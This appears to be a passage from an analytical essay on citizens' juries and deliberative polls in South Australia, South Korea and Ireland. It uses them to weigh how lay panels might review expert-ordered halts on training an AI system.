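In March 2015 the South Australian government set up the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission, a public inquiry into whether the state could take on more of the nuclear industry. Rear Admiral Kevin Scarce, a former state governor, led the inquiry. It had to examine uranium mining, enrichment, nuclear power, and the storage and disposal of radioactive waste, according to the Australian Science Media Centre's *Nuclear royal commission delivers first report*. The commission heard 132 expert witnesses, 41 of them international, over 37 sitting days, according to Stephen Mullighan MP's *Your say on our nuclear involvement*. It published tentative findings in February 2016, took comments on them, and released its final report on 9 May.

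The commission made 12 recommendations. The main one, according to World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, was that the government should "pursue the opportunity" to build facilities for storing and disposing of used nuclear fuel and intermediate-level waste. The waste would come from other countries, which would pay the state to take it. Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* gives the amount as 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. Green edits an anti-nuclear newsletter and accuses the commission of a strong pro-nuclear bias, but he also reports that it rejected, on economic grounds, almost every other proposal it considered, which it probably would not have done if it were set on promoting the industry.

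Engineering News' *S Australia can safely increase nuclear participation, says report* describes the recommendation as a call for more work on whether the project was feasible. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, told the South Australian Parliament in May 2016 that the commission considered the project unachievable without broad social consent and the consent of the specific community affected. He said everyone would have a chance to give their views, but the government would make the final decision.

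### An agenda jury and a very large jury

The government created an agency to run the consultation and an advisory board to oversee it. The newDemocracy Foundation, a Sydney non-profit, designed the citizens' juries and recruited their members, and democracyCo, a South Australian company, ran the meetings.

A jury of 52 people met first, over two weekends in June and July. It read the commission's report to decide what the whole state should discuss, and chose the waste facility as the most important subject. Thousands of people then took part in public events, workshops and online discussions.

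The jury that had to answer the government's question was much bigger, with 328 members, more than most citizens' assemblies have. The organisers recruited at random to match the population's demographic profile, without selecting for views on nuclear waste, and included some members of the agenda jury. About a fifth of the 328 travelled from outside Adelaide, the capital. The jury met for six days, over three weekends in October and November, to decide "under what circumstances, if any," South Australia could "pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries". Weatherill told the South Australian Parliament in November 2016 that the jury had heard more than 100 witnesses.

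*Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, a review by newDemocracy's research director, Carson, gives the fullest account of how the members worked. On the fourth day, they spent an hour in groups of seven telling each other what they had learned. They then moved to new tables and passed on what had influenced their previous group. After that, small groups wrote down the best arguments on each side, sorted them into themes and drafted one page on each point. Carson thinks this day worked very well and that the problems came on the last two days.

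### The verdict, and what it reopened

On 6 November the jury gave Weatherill a 50-page report. Two thirds of the members did not want the state to store high-level waste "under any circumstances". According to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016), the report raised concerns about the project's economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. *Reclaiming the normative power of law* (Barry, 2025) calls the jury's answer "unequivocal", but a third of the jury disagreed, and some members gave the premier a minority report that supported further investigation.

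The commission had made consent a condition and left others to find out whether it existed, so the majority was not overruling anyone on this point. It is less clear whether a jury drawn from the whole state was the right body to find this out. Carson believes that only four of the 328 members were Indigenous, and four people could hardly speak for the Aboriginal communities on whose land a facility might be built. The jury could report that consent seemed to be missing, but it could not have given consent on those communities' behalf.

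The jury reopened the commission's findings on safety and economics. The commission had concluded that South Australia could safely do more in the nuclear industry. Its economic case rested on modelling that the consultancy Jacobs had done and a panel of economics professors had reviewed. The government's question did not require the jury to accept any of this, and several witnesses disputed the commission's assumptions.

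Members did not need to be economists to doubt the financial model. The commission itself wanted more economic analysis to test it, and so did Tim Johnson, who had managed the modelling project for Jacobs. But a single vote could not separate these doubts from objections about consent, so a member who believed the figures but thought the Aboriginal objections decisive would have voted the same way as one who did not believe the figures. If a panel overturned a halt ruling in a single vote, the experts wouldn't know whether to run better tests or accept a different level of risk.

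Part of the distrust came from the government's conduct. newDemocracy had advised it to ask the public open questions and avoid selling an answer. According to Carson, much of the material the government distributed did the opposite, and jurors arrived feeling that it was pushing something on them. Some showed the facilitators leaflets and other items as proof that the result was already settled. The opening presentations did not help, because the speakers responded to activists' attacks on the commission's integrity by explaining how it had worked. Members needed to hear what the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground.

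The choice of consultants also drew criticism. In Greens SA's *Nuclear royal commission response* (2016), Mark Parnell, the party's leader in parliament, claimed that the commission's business consultants had promoted the same dump in the 1990s. An expert body ruling on AI would face similar suspicions if its members had worked for the laboratory or one of its rivals.

### Complaints from both sides

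Almost everyone involved criticised how the jury's witnesses were chosen. Haydon Manning, a political scientist at Flinders University who testified to the jury, calls the selection "bizarre". In *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016), he writes that a reference group of 12 organisations drew up a list of 160 names. By his count, five of the organisations opposed the project and only a couple supported it. Jurors took the list home after the first day, with short biographical notes. Late on the second day, the organisers stuck 40 more names to a wall, without notes, and gave each juror five red stickers to vote with.

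A small group can easily swing a vote like this. If all 328 members used their stickers, the 200 names received 1,640 in total, an average of about eight each. Thirty members who agreed on the same five witnesses could have given each of them 30 stickers. Manning was told that some gaming seemed to have occurred, but he gives no count.

In the vote, members chose no economist who could explain the commission's modelling, so democracyCo added three witnesses. Its chief executive, Emma Lawson, said it did so because members had written down questions about the modelling, regulation and the health effects of radiation but had not chosen anyone who could answer them. According to Manning, democracyCo's efforts to restore balance included a session at which Mike Young, the economist who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on modelling, had 12 minutes to set out the case. The economists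 who opposed it had more than 100 minutes over the day. Young told Manning it was the most biased process he had ever seen.

Some members thought the same intervention was biased the other way. Brett Aylen, an architect on the jury, felt "a little bit manipulated" when the facilitators added people the jury had not voted for, according to InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016). He said it would have been more acceptable if they had declared beforehand that they might do it. Lawson called the practice standard. Both may be right, and a rule about who can add witnesses, and for what reasons, would have been easy to publish.

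Manning also suspects that people who loathe anything nuclear were more willing than others to give up three weekends. Carson disputes this. She says about 5% of the members, or roughly 16 of the 328 jurors, held strong views, which is about the share she would expect in the wider population. Neither witness is neutral, since Manning wanted the state to keep investigating the project and Carson was reviewing her own organisation's work. Manning was also there for one day and relied partly on conversations with jurors afterwards.

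Carson confirms that a faction formed. Red dots meaning "no" began to appear on name tags, and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from members who felt intimidated. According to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), the official advisory board also reported concern that some jurors had pressured others while the report was being written. It is hard to tell how much this affected the verdict. If all 328 voted, about 219 were against the project, so the faction would have had to turn at least 55 people to decide the majority, which is a large number to intimidate. But if the rules had required a two-thirds majority, a few votes could have changed the outcome.

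The jury's size made the process harder. The board called the scale "unprecedented" and a problem, and suggested that the state had never before used such a process for a subject this complex and emotive. newDemocracy had proposed the larger group to hear from a broad cross-section of the public, but its executive director, Iain Walker, conceded that groups of 350 "have a different social dynamic". Carson now thinks the organisers should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days and then brought them together. She admits that the final report was not of the usual quality because sessions ran late on the second-to-last day and left less time for writing. She also found insights in it that had not emerged from the commission, a parliamentary inquiry or 40,000 online comments.

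Carson would have given the whole consultation two years. The government allowed six months because it faced an economic crisis and did not want to seem slow to act on jobs. A government with a halted AI laboratory would be under at least as much pressure to hurry.

Oversight was also unclear. The advisory board pointed out that it had not chosen the method or the organisations that ran it. Carson complains that the board's members had no experience of this kind of deliberation and first met newDemocracy on the morning the agenda jury began. She adds that her organisation never had the final say over the process. Who runs an AI panel would need to be decided before any halt, when nobody yet knows which side a given choice would favour.

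Before the verdict, critics had mostly accused the organisers of manufacturing consent for the dump, and Walker said afterwards that they should "eat their words". The result is good evidence that the government did not control the jury, but it does not show that the hearings were fair, since a process can be biased against the government that pays for it. newDemocracy Foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* describes a stricter test that the foundation had set itself: whether the public would look back and think "That was fair enough", even if they disagreed with the decision. Manning and Young plainly did not think the process was fair enough.

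### How the plan ended

The verdict did not bind the government, and Weatherill did not accept it at once, saying he had to consider all the community's views. On 14 November he promised a referendum to restore "bipartisanship and broad social consent" (World Nuclear News, *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal*, 2016). The next day the government accepted nine of the commission's 12 recommendations, including more uranium mining (World Nuclear News, *South Australia government responds to Royal Commission*, 2016).

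The opposition had already turned against the project. Steven Marshall, the leader of the state's Liberal Party, declared it dead in the week after the verdict. Nigel McBride of Business SA, a business group that had supported the project, said, "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." According to the activist website linksunten, Weatherill also called it dead in 2017 and said Labor would not pursue it in government.

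McBride's two causes are hard to separate. Manning was urging the government to amend a state law from 2000, with Liberal support, so that it could spend public money testing the commission's model. If the Liberals had backed the project, Weatherill might have bypassed the jury and held his referendum. If the jury had approved the plan, the Liberals might have found it harder to oppose. The jury had no formal power to stop the plan, but its verdict gave opponents a strong argument and left the premier without the consent his own experts had required. An advisory panel that reviewed a halt ruling could have similar influence. If it found against the experts, politicians who already wanted the laboratory to restart would have a respectable reason to allow it.

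### Refusing a start and undoing a stop

When the South Australian jury refused, the state remained without a waste facility, and any later government could ask the question again. Distrust of experts kept nuclear waste out of South Australia, but the same distrust could lead a panel to vote against a halt ruling and let developers restart an AI system that AI experts thought too dangerous to run.

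The effect of distrust depends on what the experts are recommending and what happens if citizens turn them down.

| Decision | What the experts recommend | What happens if the panel rejects their advice |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia's waste facility | Pursue the project | The state builds nothing |
| Prior ratification of a halt | Stop the work | The work continues |
| Review of an interim halt | Keep the work stopped | The work restarts |
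| Lifting a halt, if the experts approve the new safeguards | Let the work restart | The work stays stopped |

A rough calculation shows how much distrust it would take to undo a halt. Suppose a panel member would support a halt at any chance of danger above 10%, the threshold in the earlier false-alarm example. The experts put the danger at 30%. Before the hearings, the member would have guessed 5%. If *t* is the weight that the member gives to the experts' estimate, from 0 to 1, the member's own estimate becomes

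30*t* + 5(1 − *t*) per cent,

which is above 10% whenever *t* is more than 0.2. The member could therefore discount most of what the experts said and still vote to keep the halt. If the experts had put the danger at 12%, *t* would have to be above about 0.7, and fairly mild distrust would be enough to end it. Close rulings are the ones that a sceptical panel would be most likely to overturn, and in those cases the experts themselves may be least sure.

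Citizens who distrust the experts may also distrust the AI developer. In South Australia the government and its commission were on the same side, so suspicion of either one was a reason to vote no. In a dispute over a halt, the experts would want the work stopped and the developer would usually want it to continue. A member who thought both were hiding something might well leave the halt in place because it seemed safer, or might decide that the experts were serving a rival company. The South Australian case can't show which suspicion would be stronger.

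If ending an interim halt required a 75% vote, a majority as large as South Australia's two thirds could not end it, even if that majority had correctly recognised a false alarm.

South Australia is a better guide to lifting a halt than to imposing one. If a laboratory spent six months on new safeguards and the experts agreed that it could restart under certain conditions, the public would hear official assurances about safety from people with an interest in going ahead, as South Australians did in 2016. The public might refuse for the same reasons, despite the experts' approval, and an advertising campaign for the restart could make refusal more likely. A year after the Adelaide verdict, a South Korean panel faced a similar decision about whether to finish two nuclear reactors on which construction had already stopped.

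## South Korea, 2017: citizens decide whether halted reactors are finished

The South Korean government stopped work on two partly built reactors before asking a panel chosen by lottery whether to finish them, whereas the Adelaide jury considered a project that nobody had begun. Of the five jobs a panel could do, the Korean panel's was review after the halt, and there is no closer precedent for it. The parallel is imperfect because the halt came from a president's election promise, not from an expert finding, and the Korean Nuclear Society, the field's learned society, campaigned against the halt.

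### A pledge, a letter and a board vote

Moon Jae-in won the presidency in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and to stop construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6, on the south-east coast. When work stopped, the project was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Kim Ji-hyung chaired the committee that ran the public deliberation. According to his closing statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (2017), Moon softened his promise about these two reactors once in office, and the government decided to seek public agreement instead, taking into account safety, the money already spent, the compensation it would owe and the country's spare generating capacity.

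On 29 June the industry ministry wrote to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the public company building the reactors, to ask for its cooperation in temporarily suspending construction. On 14 July KHNP's board voted for the suspension. Three days later the prime minister issued a directive that set up the process for deciding what to do next. These dates come from *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a chronology that supports resuming construction, and from the government's later announcement, *신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정* (2017).

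The halt had a thin legal basis. There was no act of parliament and no new safety ruling, and the regulator had approved construction only the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The ministry had only made a request, so the formal decision belonged to KHNP's board, and opponents could ask why a company should stop a licensed project because a minister asked. The citizens couldn't settle that, because their question was whether to finish the reactors, not whether the government had the right to stop them. The committee's outline for their briefing book put legality under "other items", along with ethics and the environment. If a halt on AI training rested on a letter to a laboratory, someone, probably a shareholder, would raise the same objection.

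The government picked the committee's nine members from 17 candidates in the social sciences, science and technology, survey research and conflict management, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation. The two camps could object to candidates beforehand. The committee started on 24 July and, under the directive, was to dissolve on the day it announced its results, which was 20 October.

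### Choosing 500 people

The committee used a version of the deliberative poll, a method created by the American political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the subject, and then answers again. Each participant filled in a form, and the committee wrote the recommendations from the totals.

Interviewers reached 39,919 people by phone between 25 August and 10 September, and 20,006 completed the survey. It asked whether they wanted construction to stop or resume, or were undecided, and whether they could attend the meetings. The committee sorted the 5,981 who were willing to attend into 30 groups by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and drew 500 in proportion. Of those, 478 attended the orientation on 16 September and 471 finished the process, according to the official report by the Public Deliberation Committee on Shin-Gori Nuclear Reactors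 No. 5 & 6, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017).

Using opinion as a quota answers much of the complaint Manning made in Adelaide, that people who loathe nuclear power are keener to volunteer. The Korean panel began with the same split on the reactors as the larger sample of 20,006. Its members were more opinionated about the long-term future of nuclear power, with 7.5% having no opinion, compared with 16.8% of the larger sample. Among people with an opinion, the share who wanted less nuclear power was similar, at about 49% in the panel and 47% in the larger sample.

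Not all of the panel members were eager. One, who worked nights and went to the orientation without having slept, wrote about the experience in Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다* (2017). From the bus, the member saw people demonstrating for the reactors and briefly worried that they might take it out on the panel if the decision went against them.

### The fight over the briefing book

Both sides helped write the book that members were to study, and their disagreements over it nearly wrecked the exercise. The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, and the Korean Nuclear Society argued for resuming, while a coalition of civic groups argued for stopping. The two sides couldn't agree on chapter headings. The industry side wanted to open with whether nuclear power was economical, while the civic groups wanted to open with the background to the exercise and energy policy around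 the world. The committee imposed its own outline on 24 August.

On 8 September both sides agreed that the committee would settle disputed points and that nobody would rewrite a draft wholesale. Two days later, according to the chronology, the civic groups submitted a draft with at least 40% of the text changed. The committee rejected it. On 13 September, three days before the orientation, the civic groups withdrew from the whole schedule, saying the committee was not neutral.

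The committee gave way and agreed that the civic groups could revise their text. Its head of staff asked the industry side to accept this so that the exercise could continue. The industry side refused at first, then consented on 21 September. The walkout had worked because the committee had a fixed end date and could hardly present both sides with one of them missing. The developer of a halted AI system would have even more leverage because it would also hold most of the evidence. Rules for an AI panel would need to cover a party that refuses to take part, perhaps by letting the panel go ahead and draw its own conclusions from the refusal.

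The industry side then had complaints of its own. On 20 September the committee asked ministries to make KHNP and state-funded research institutes stop campaigning for the reactors. In a press release, the delegation for resuming construction (신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단, 2017) objected that the government was still publicising its own phase-out. The committee later ruled that researchers from state institutes could speak at its events. When the book came out on 28 September, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that 12 of the 19 items its side had challenged in the opposing text remained unchanged, without even a footnote. According to Participedia, experts had checked the book's numerical claims, but nobody reviewed its other arguments.

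The finished book had 70 pages, with two chapters by the committee and one by each side. Half the copies printed the two sides' chapters in reverse order. Members had 15 days to read it and watch 11 video lectures. On 13 October they gathered in Cheonan for three days. After each round of presentations, they spent an hour in groups of nine or ten and agreed on one question for each side. Speakers had two minutes to answer and two more to rebut each other.

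Many members wanted more time to talk. An hour split among ten people gives each person six minutes, and the groups spent part of the hour wording their questions. The complaint matters because *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, a statistical study of the panel, found that these discussions were a particularly important influence on members who changed their choice.

### How opinion moved

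The committee polled members four times and asked about the reactors in three of the polls. In the last poll, it asked the question again without an undecided option.

| Poll | Resume | Stop | Undecided | Share for resuming among those who had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By phone, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| First day in Cheonan | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| Last day in Cheonan | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
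| Last day, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

The government cited the growth in the gap between the two sides, from 9 points to 19, as a reason for accepting the result. The last column makes that growth less impressive. Only 7.5% of the panel switched sides. The undecided split about 55 to 45 in favour of resuming, much like those who already had an opinion, so the gap widened mainly because fewer people remained undecided. A phone poll that ignored the undecided would have come within three points of the verdict.

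Although the total stayed stable, opinion shifted considerably within age groups. Among members in their twenties who had a view at the start, about 38% wanted to resume construction. By the end, 57% of that age group did. Among the over-60s, support fell from about 85% to 78%. These groups had roughly 70 and 110 people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that young and old came closer together. Members answered an average of 2.8 of 8 factual questions correctly at the orientation and 6.0 at the end, and the two camps scored about the same.

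It is harder to know what caused the changes. The country was arguing about the reactors on television at the same time, and after the first poll the committee questioned only panel members. *Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article in Korea JoongAng Daily, recommended interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 on the same weekend, which would have helped separate the effect of the Cheonan meeting from that of the news.

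Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, argued that the last presentation swayed the final answers. Members' written comments often asked for help for people living near the plants, a subject the materials had barely mentioned but a speaker for stopping construction raised just before the final poll. This is decent evidence that the presentation influenced the comments but little evidence that it influenced the vote, particularly as the programme listed the speakers for resuming construction second in that session.

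Two days before the members met, the committee announced how it would interpret the result. If the gap between the two sides was larger than the sampling error, it would recommend what the majority wanted. If not, it would consider the trend across the polls and the answers to other questions. The members favored finishing the reactors by 275 to 196, or 59.5% to 40.5% after the committee weighted the responses. The sampling error was ±3.6 points on each share, or about 7 points on the gap, so the 19-point gap was large enough for the committee to recommend finishing them. Under a rule requiring 75% support, the reactors would have stayed unfinished.

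### A second majority, with different people in it

The committee also asked what should happen to nuclear power in the long run, which went beyond the original task. On the last day 53.2% of members wanted less of it, up from 45.6% at the start, while 35.5% wanted to keep the current level and 9.7% wanted more. Kim Ji-hyung said the committee added the question because nuclear industry and academic groups had made the whole phase-out part of their argument for the reactors, although, according to the chronology, the industry side asked more than once to limit discussion to the two units.

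Se Young Jang wrote in a 2017 article for the Carnegie Endowment that most respondents "ironically" supported both restarting construction and scaling nuclear power down. The committee's breakdown contradicts this. Of the 59.5% of members who wanted to resume construction, 32.2% wanted less nuclear power, so only about 19% of the panel held both views. Among those who wanted to stop, 84.0% wanted less nuclear power, and they made up most of the majority for scaling it down.

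That may be why the result suited so many people. On 24 October the cabinet accepted both recommendations. KHNP would finish the reactors, and the government would cancel the other reactors it had planned, refuse to extend the lives of old ones, and reduce the total from 24 in 2017 to 14 in 2038. An editorial, *‘신고리 재개’ 결론, 脫원전도 과감히 정리를* (2017), objected that the government was using the second recommendation to save a policy it should have dropped. If somebody adds a question about AI in general to a panel's review of a halt on one AI system, the answer could easily be used in the same way.

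The committee hoped that decisions made this way would outlast a change of government. The decision to resume construction did, and the units became Saeul 3 and 4, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023). The recommendation to reduce nuclear power did not last. In January 2026 the national electricity plan included new reactors again, and Asia Business Daily reported two polls in which 69.6% and 61.9% of respondents wanted them to go ahead.

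### What the pause cost

KHNP expected a three-month suspension to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million) for maintaining equipment and the site, according to World Nuclear News. The October editorial also puts the loss at 100 billion won, but its figure may come from that forecast. After the verdict, the government announced that KHNP would compensate its contractors for what they had spent during the pause, but the two sides still had to negotiate the amount.

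The bill therefore went to a public company, which presumably passed it on to electricity customers or taxpayers, while the ministry that had asked for the pause paid nothing directly. The forecast was about 6% of what the project had already cost. The phone survey's list of reasons for resuming included 2.8 trillion won in damage from cancelling the reactors, 28 times the forecast.

### Whether the losers accepted it

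Before anyone knew the result, the committee asked members whether they would respect one that went against their own view. Of the panel, 93.2% said they would, including about a third who said so without reservation. The figure is encouraging, but accepting a loss is harder than promising to, and the members had just spent a month on the process.

The industry side won, so its reaction is weak evidence. Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and Korean Nuclear Society (2017) thanked the members for a wise judgment, but regretted unverified data and limits on which experts could take part. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색*, observed that environmental groups, which had lost, were too disappointed to analyse the data at all. In The Dissolve's essay *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a supporter of the phase-out who had long argued for listening to the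 public on science policy called the decision "ridiculous".

Jang expected the double verdict to ease the conflict and give the phase-out some legitimacy at home, but pointed out in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (The Diplomat, 2017) that there had been too little time and too little attention to people living near the plant. The committee had refused to give those residents extra weight, arguing that this would damage the survey's credibility.

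In 2020, 81.4% of a panel of 145 Gyeongju residents supported expanding the storage for spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant, but anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had excluded the neighbouring city of Ulsan (Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*). The majority was much larger than in 2017, but that did not make the result more acceptable to people who thought the wrong public had voted. Critics could easily make the same complaint about any national panel on AI, because a halted system might affect people in every country.

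Governments do not always accept a panel's conclusion. *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* compares Shin-Gori with a panel on a hospital in Jeju, whose conclusion the authorities rejected. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean panels on nuclear policy and argued that deliberation works better when members have reason to think the outcome will count. Moon had promised beforehand to respect the recommendation, according to Aju Daily, and he kept his promise even though the recommendation went against his campaign pledge. He then asked the people who had voted for that pledge to "respect and accept" the result (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). Weatherill had made no such promise in South Australia.

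### What a halt on AI training could copy

The interim halt is the easiest part to copy. KHNP stopped building but looked after the site, so both outcomes remained possible when the citizens voted. A laboratory could do much the same by saving a partly trained model and not training it further. A clear majority voted to resume construction, even though stopping work first may have put pressure on members to vote against the reactors, as some commentators complained.

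The deadline is also worth copying. The committee's mandate ended on the day it reported, so its work could not drag on. But its published rule did not specify what would happen to the reactors if the members split evenly, so the committee would have had to use its judgment. For an AI system that some experts think dangerous, the law should settle in advance whether the halt lapses or continues if the panel reaches no clear answer.

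Giving members only two answers to choose from made the result clear but left out detail, so the committee also asked what should happen if construction resumed and what should happen if it stopped. If it resumed, members most often wanted stricter safety standards, followed by more investment in renewable energy and a quick solution for spent fuel. Asia Business Daily reported that KHNP has run a citizens' group to monitor the construction since 2018. As in Cambridge, lay people let the work go ahead and asked for safeguards.

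Moon's promise would be the hardest of the four to imitate, because its value came from the risk he took in making it. A legislature could make the panel's verdict binding, so that it would depend less on one politician's word.

### What would not carry over

The South Korean government had to stop only one company, which was publicly owned and halted construction after receiving a letter. No rival was building reactors to overtake it, whereas some of an AI laboratory's rivals are in countries that wouldn't comply with such a letter.

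The evidence was also public. Both sides could present their case in a book, on video and on national television, and they disagreed about familiar things such as accidents, electricity bills and waste. Even so, it was hard to agree on what the book should say, and it could be harder with a ruling to halt AI development, where some of the evidence might have to be kept secret.

Finally, a reactor that was 29.5% complete in July was still 29.5% complete in October, so members voted on the same reactor they had studied. A saved AI model doesn't change either, but developers can do more with it as chips get cheaper, training methods improve, and new tools let it do things it couldn't do when the experts tested it. A laboratory that restarted after three months could soon have a stronger system than the one the panel had heard about. Members voting to resume would therefore have to specify the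 level of ability they allowed, and the experts would have to test again when the model reached it.

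## Ireland, 2012 to 2024: from assembly to parliament to referendum

South Korea's cabinet accepted its panel's verdict within four days. In Ireland, a citizens' proposal to change the constitution goes through more steps. Members chosen by lot recommend a change, a committee of parliament examines it, the government drafts an amendment, parliament passes it, and then the electorate votes. Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, but politicians can drop or rewrite the citizens' proposal before the vote.

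### The Constitutional Convention and the votes of 2015

The Constitutional Convention met from December 2012 to March 2014 and had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. Twenty-nine of the politicians sat in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, and four represented parties from Northern Ireland. The government promised to respond formally to each recommendation and debate it in parliament, but not to adopt it.

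Two of the Convention's recommendations went to referendum on 22 May 2015. Voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38% but refused, by 73% to 27%, to lower the minimum age for the president from 35 to 21, so the Convention's support did not guarantee that the public would approve an amendment.

### Five weekends on abortion

Irish voters put a ban on abortion into the constitution in 1983, by a two-thirds majority. Under this Eighth Amendment, the state acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The wording was too general to guide doctors. In 1992 the Supreme Court interpreted it as allowing abortion when the mother's life was at risk, including from suicide, but parliament did not pass a law implementing that ruling until 2013.

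In 2016 a minority government needed the support of an independent member of parliament who would join it only if it took up the abortion question. That July, parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider five topics, starting with abortion. It had 99 citizens and was chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. This time no politicians were members.

The Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members received briefing papers in advance and heard from experts on medicine, law and ethics, campaigners from both sides, and people with personal experience of the ban. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a survey of the members, reports that the organisers wanted the expert presentations to be as objective as possible, though they sometimes paired experts who disagreed.

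On the last weekend, members agreed the wording of the ballots before voting, and changes to the wording and structure delayed the vote, according to The University Times (2017). The first ballot asked whether to keep the article in full. Under the rules printed on the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, a majority for keeping it would have ended the process. The Journal reported that 87% voted against keeping it in full. Members then chose to replace the article with a provision that explicitly authorised parliament to legislate, which Laffoy said was "for the avoidance of doubt" (Donegal Woman (2017)).

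For each reason listed on the final ballot, members could oppose abortion or allow it up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks or at any stage. According to the breakdown on newDemocracy's website, 93% voted to allow it when there was a real physical risk to the woman's life and 90% when the risk was suicide. Members also voted 64% to 36% to allow it early in pregnancy without restriction as to reasons, which surprised most commentators.

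A special committee of parliament then examined the Assembly's report. It recommended a referendum and, following the Assembly's lead, set out what a later law might contain. In May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%, on a turnout of 64%.

### How closely the Assembly matched the voters

The Gazette compared the Assembly's 64% with the predicted referendum result, but the two figures, though close, come from different questions. Voters were deciding whether to remove the ban. The nearest equivalent in the Assembly was the first ballot, in which 87% of members voted against keeping the article in full. That figure slightly overstates support for removal, since members who wanted only a small amendment also had to vote this way. The nearest public equivalent to the 64% comes from the exit poll by RTÉ, the state broadcaster, in which 52% of voters favoured abortion on request up to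 12 weeks. The Assembly was more liberal than the electorate on both questions.

One reason is that the assembly had few opponents of abortion reform. The organisers did not let Farrell and colleagues ask members about abortion until the third weekend. By then 62% wanted to change the constitutional position, the same share that favoured repeal in a national phone poll. Only 9% wanted to leave it alone, compared with 23% of the public. A random draw would very rarely produce so large a gap. Some opponents could have changed their minds during the first two weekends, but at the first weekend only 5% of members opposed changing the constitution in general, compared with 22% of the public.

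Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives turned the recruiters down. News coverage of the campaign for repeal was climbing in October 2016, when most members were recruited, and people who feel outnumbered may not want to spend weekends arguing about the issue. The Irish organisers excluded anyone who had campaigned on the subject. They set quotas for sex, age, social class and region but not for opinion, which the Korean committee included in its quotas a year later.

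By a rough calculation, if opponents had made up 23% of the Assembly instead of 9%, the 64% would have fallen to about 54% (0.77 × 64 / 0.91). This assumes that every opponent voted against change and that the other members would have voted as they did.

| Question | Assembly's vote | With 23% opponents | Voters in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the ban | 87% | about 74% | 66.4% |
| Abortion on request in early pregnancy | 64% | about 54% | 52% (exit poll) |

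The skew did not reverse either majority, but it added at least 10 points to each, which would be enough to decide a close vote on a halt ruling, or one that needed a supermajority.

Members also became slightly more liberal as the weekends went on. The undecided moved most, and members without a university degree were more likely than graduates to change their position. Farrell and colleagues could not tell whether these members had learned something or had gone along with the initial majority. The same doubt would arise about a panel on AI whose members mostly started on one side, unless the organisers balanced opinions when recruiting.

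### Seven members whom nobody had drawn by lot

In February 2018, three months before the referendum, the Citizens' Assembly announced that seven of its members had been recruited improperly. RED C, the market research company that recruited members, was supposed to send interviewers door to door in randomly selected areas. Over Christmas, one recruiter instead filled vacancies by phone with people found through friends and family. Seven of the thirteen members who joined for the January meeting had been recruited this way.

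The Assembly's staff discovered through a random check of the recruitment that seven members had not been randomly recruited. The seven had to leave, and RED C suspended the recruiter, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited*. RED C audited all its work for the Assembly and concluded that this was an isolated incident. The Assembly published the audit.

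They had attended only one weekend, on how to run referendums, long after the votes on abortion. Laffoy reviewed that weekend's results and ruled that it was impossible to establish the majority's view on four questions. Two of those proposals had passed with 52% and 51%, so seven votes could easily have decided them. She let the other results stand and promised full details in the report to parliament.

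This was a good way to handle it, except that the company that made the mistake also investigated it. The Pro Life Campaign, which wanted to keep the ban, called for a full audit and said the affair brought the whole process into "serious disrepute" (Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*). It also recalled that in October 2016 the Assembly had replaced a member who turned out to have belonged to a pro-choice group. The campaign had already called the Assembly a "farce" in 2017, so the mistake probably didn't cause its distrust. But the mistake gave opponents a documented grievance, and a developer fighting a halt would look hard for a similar one.

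The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* lists 53 replacements between October 2016 and the end of the Assembly, whose members were paid only expenses. At least 13 people joined after the hearings on abortion had begun, so some members who voted in April 2017 had missed earlier evidence. A panel reviewing a halt would have to fill its seats much faster than the Assembly did, which would make shortcuts more tempting. The organisers could recruit a reserve list before any halt and check it before the first vote.

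### What voters knew of the Assembly

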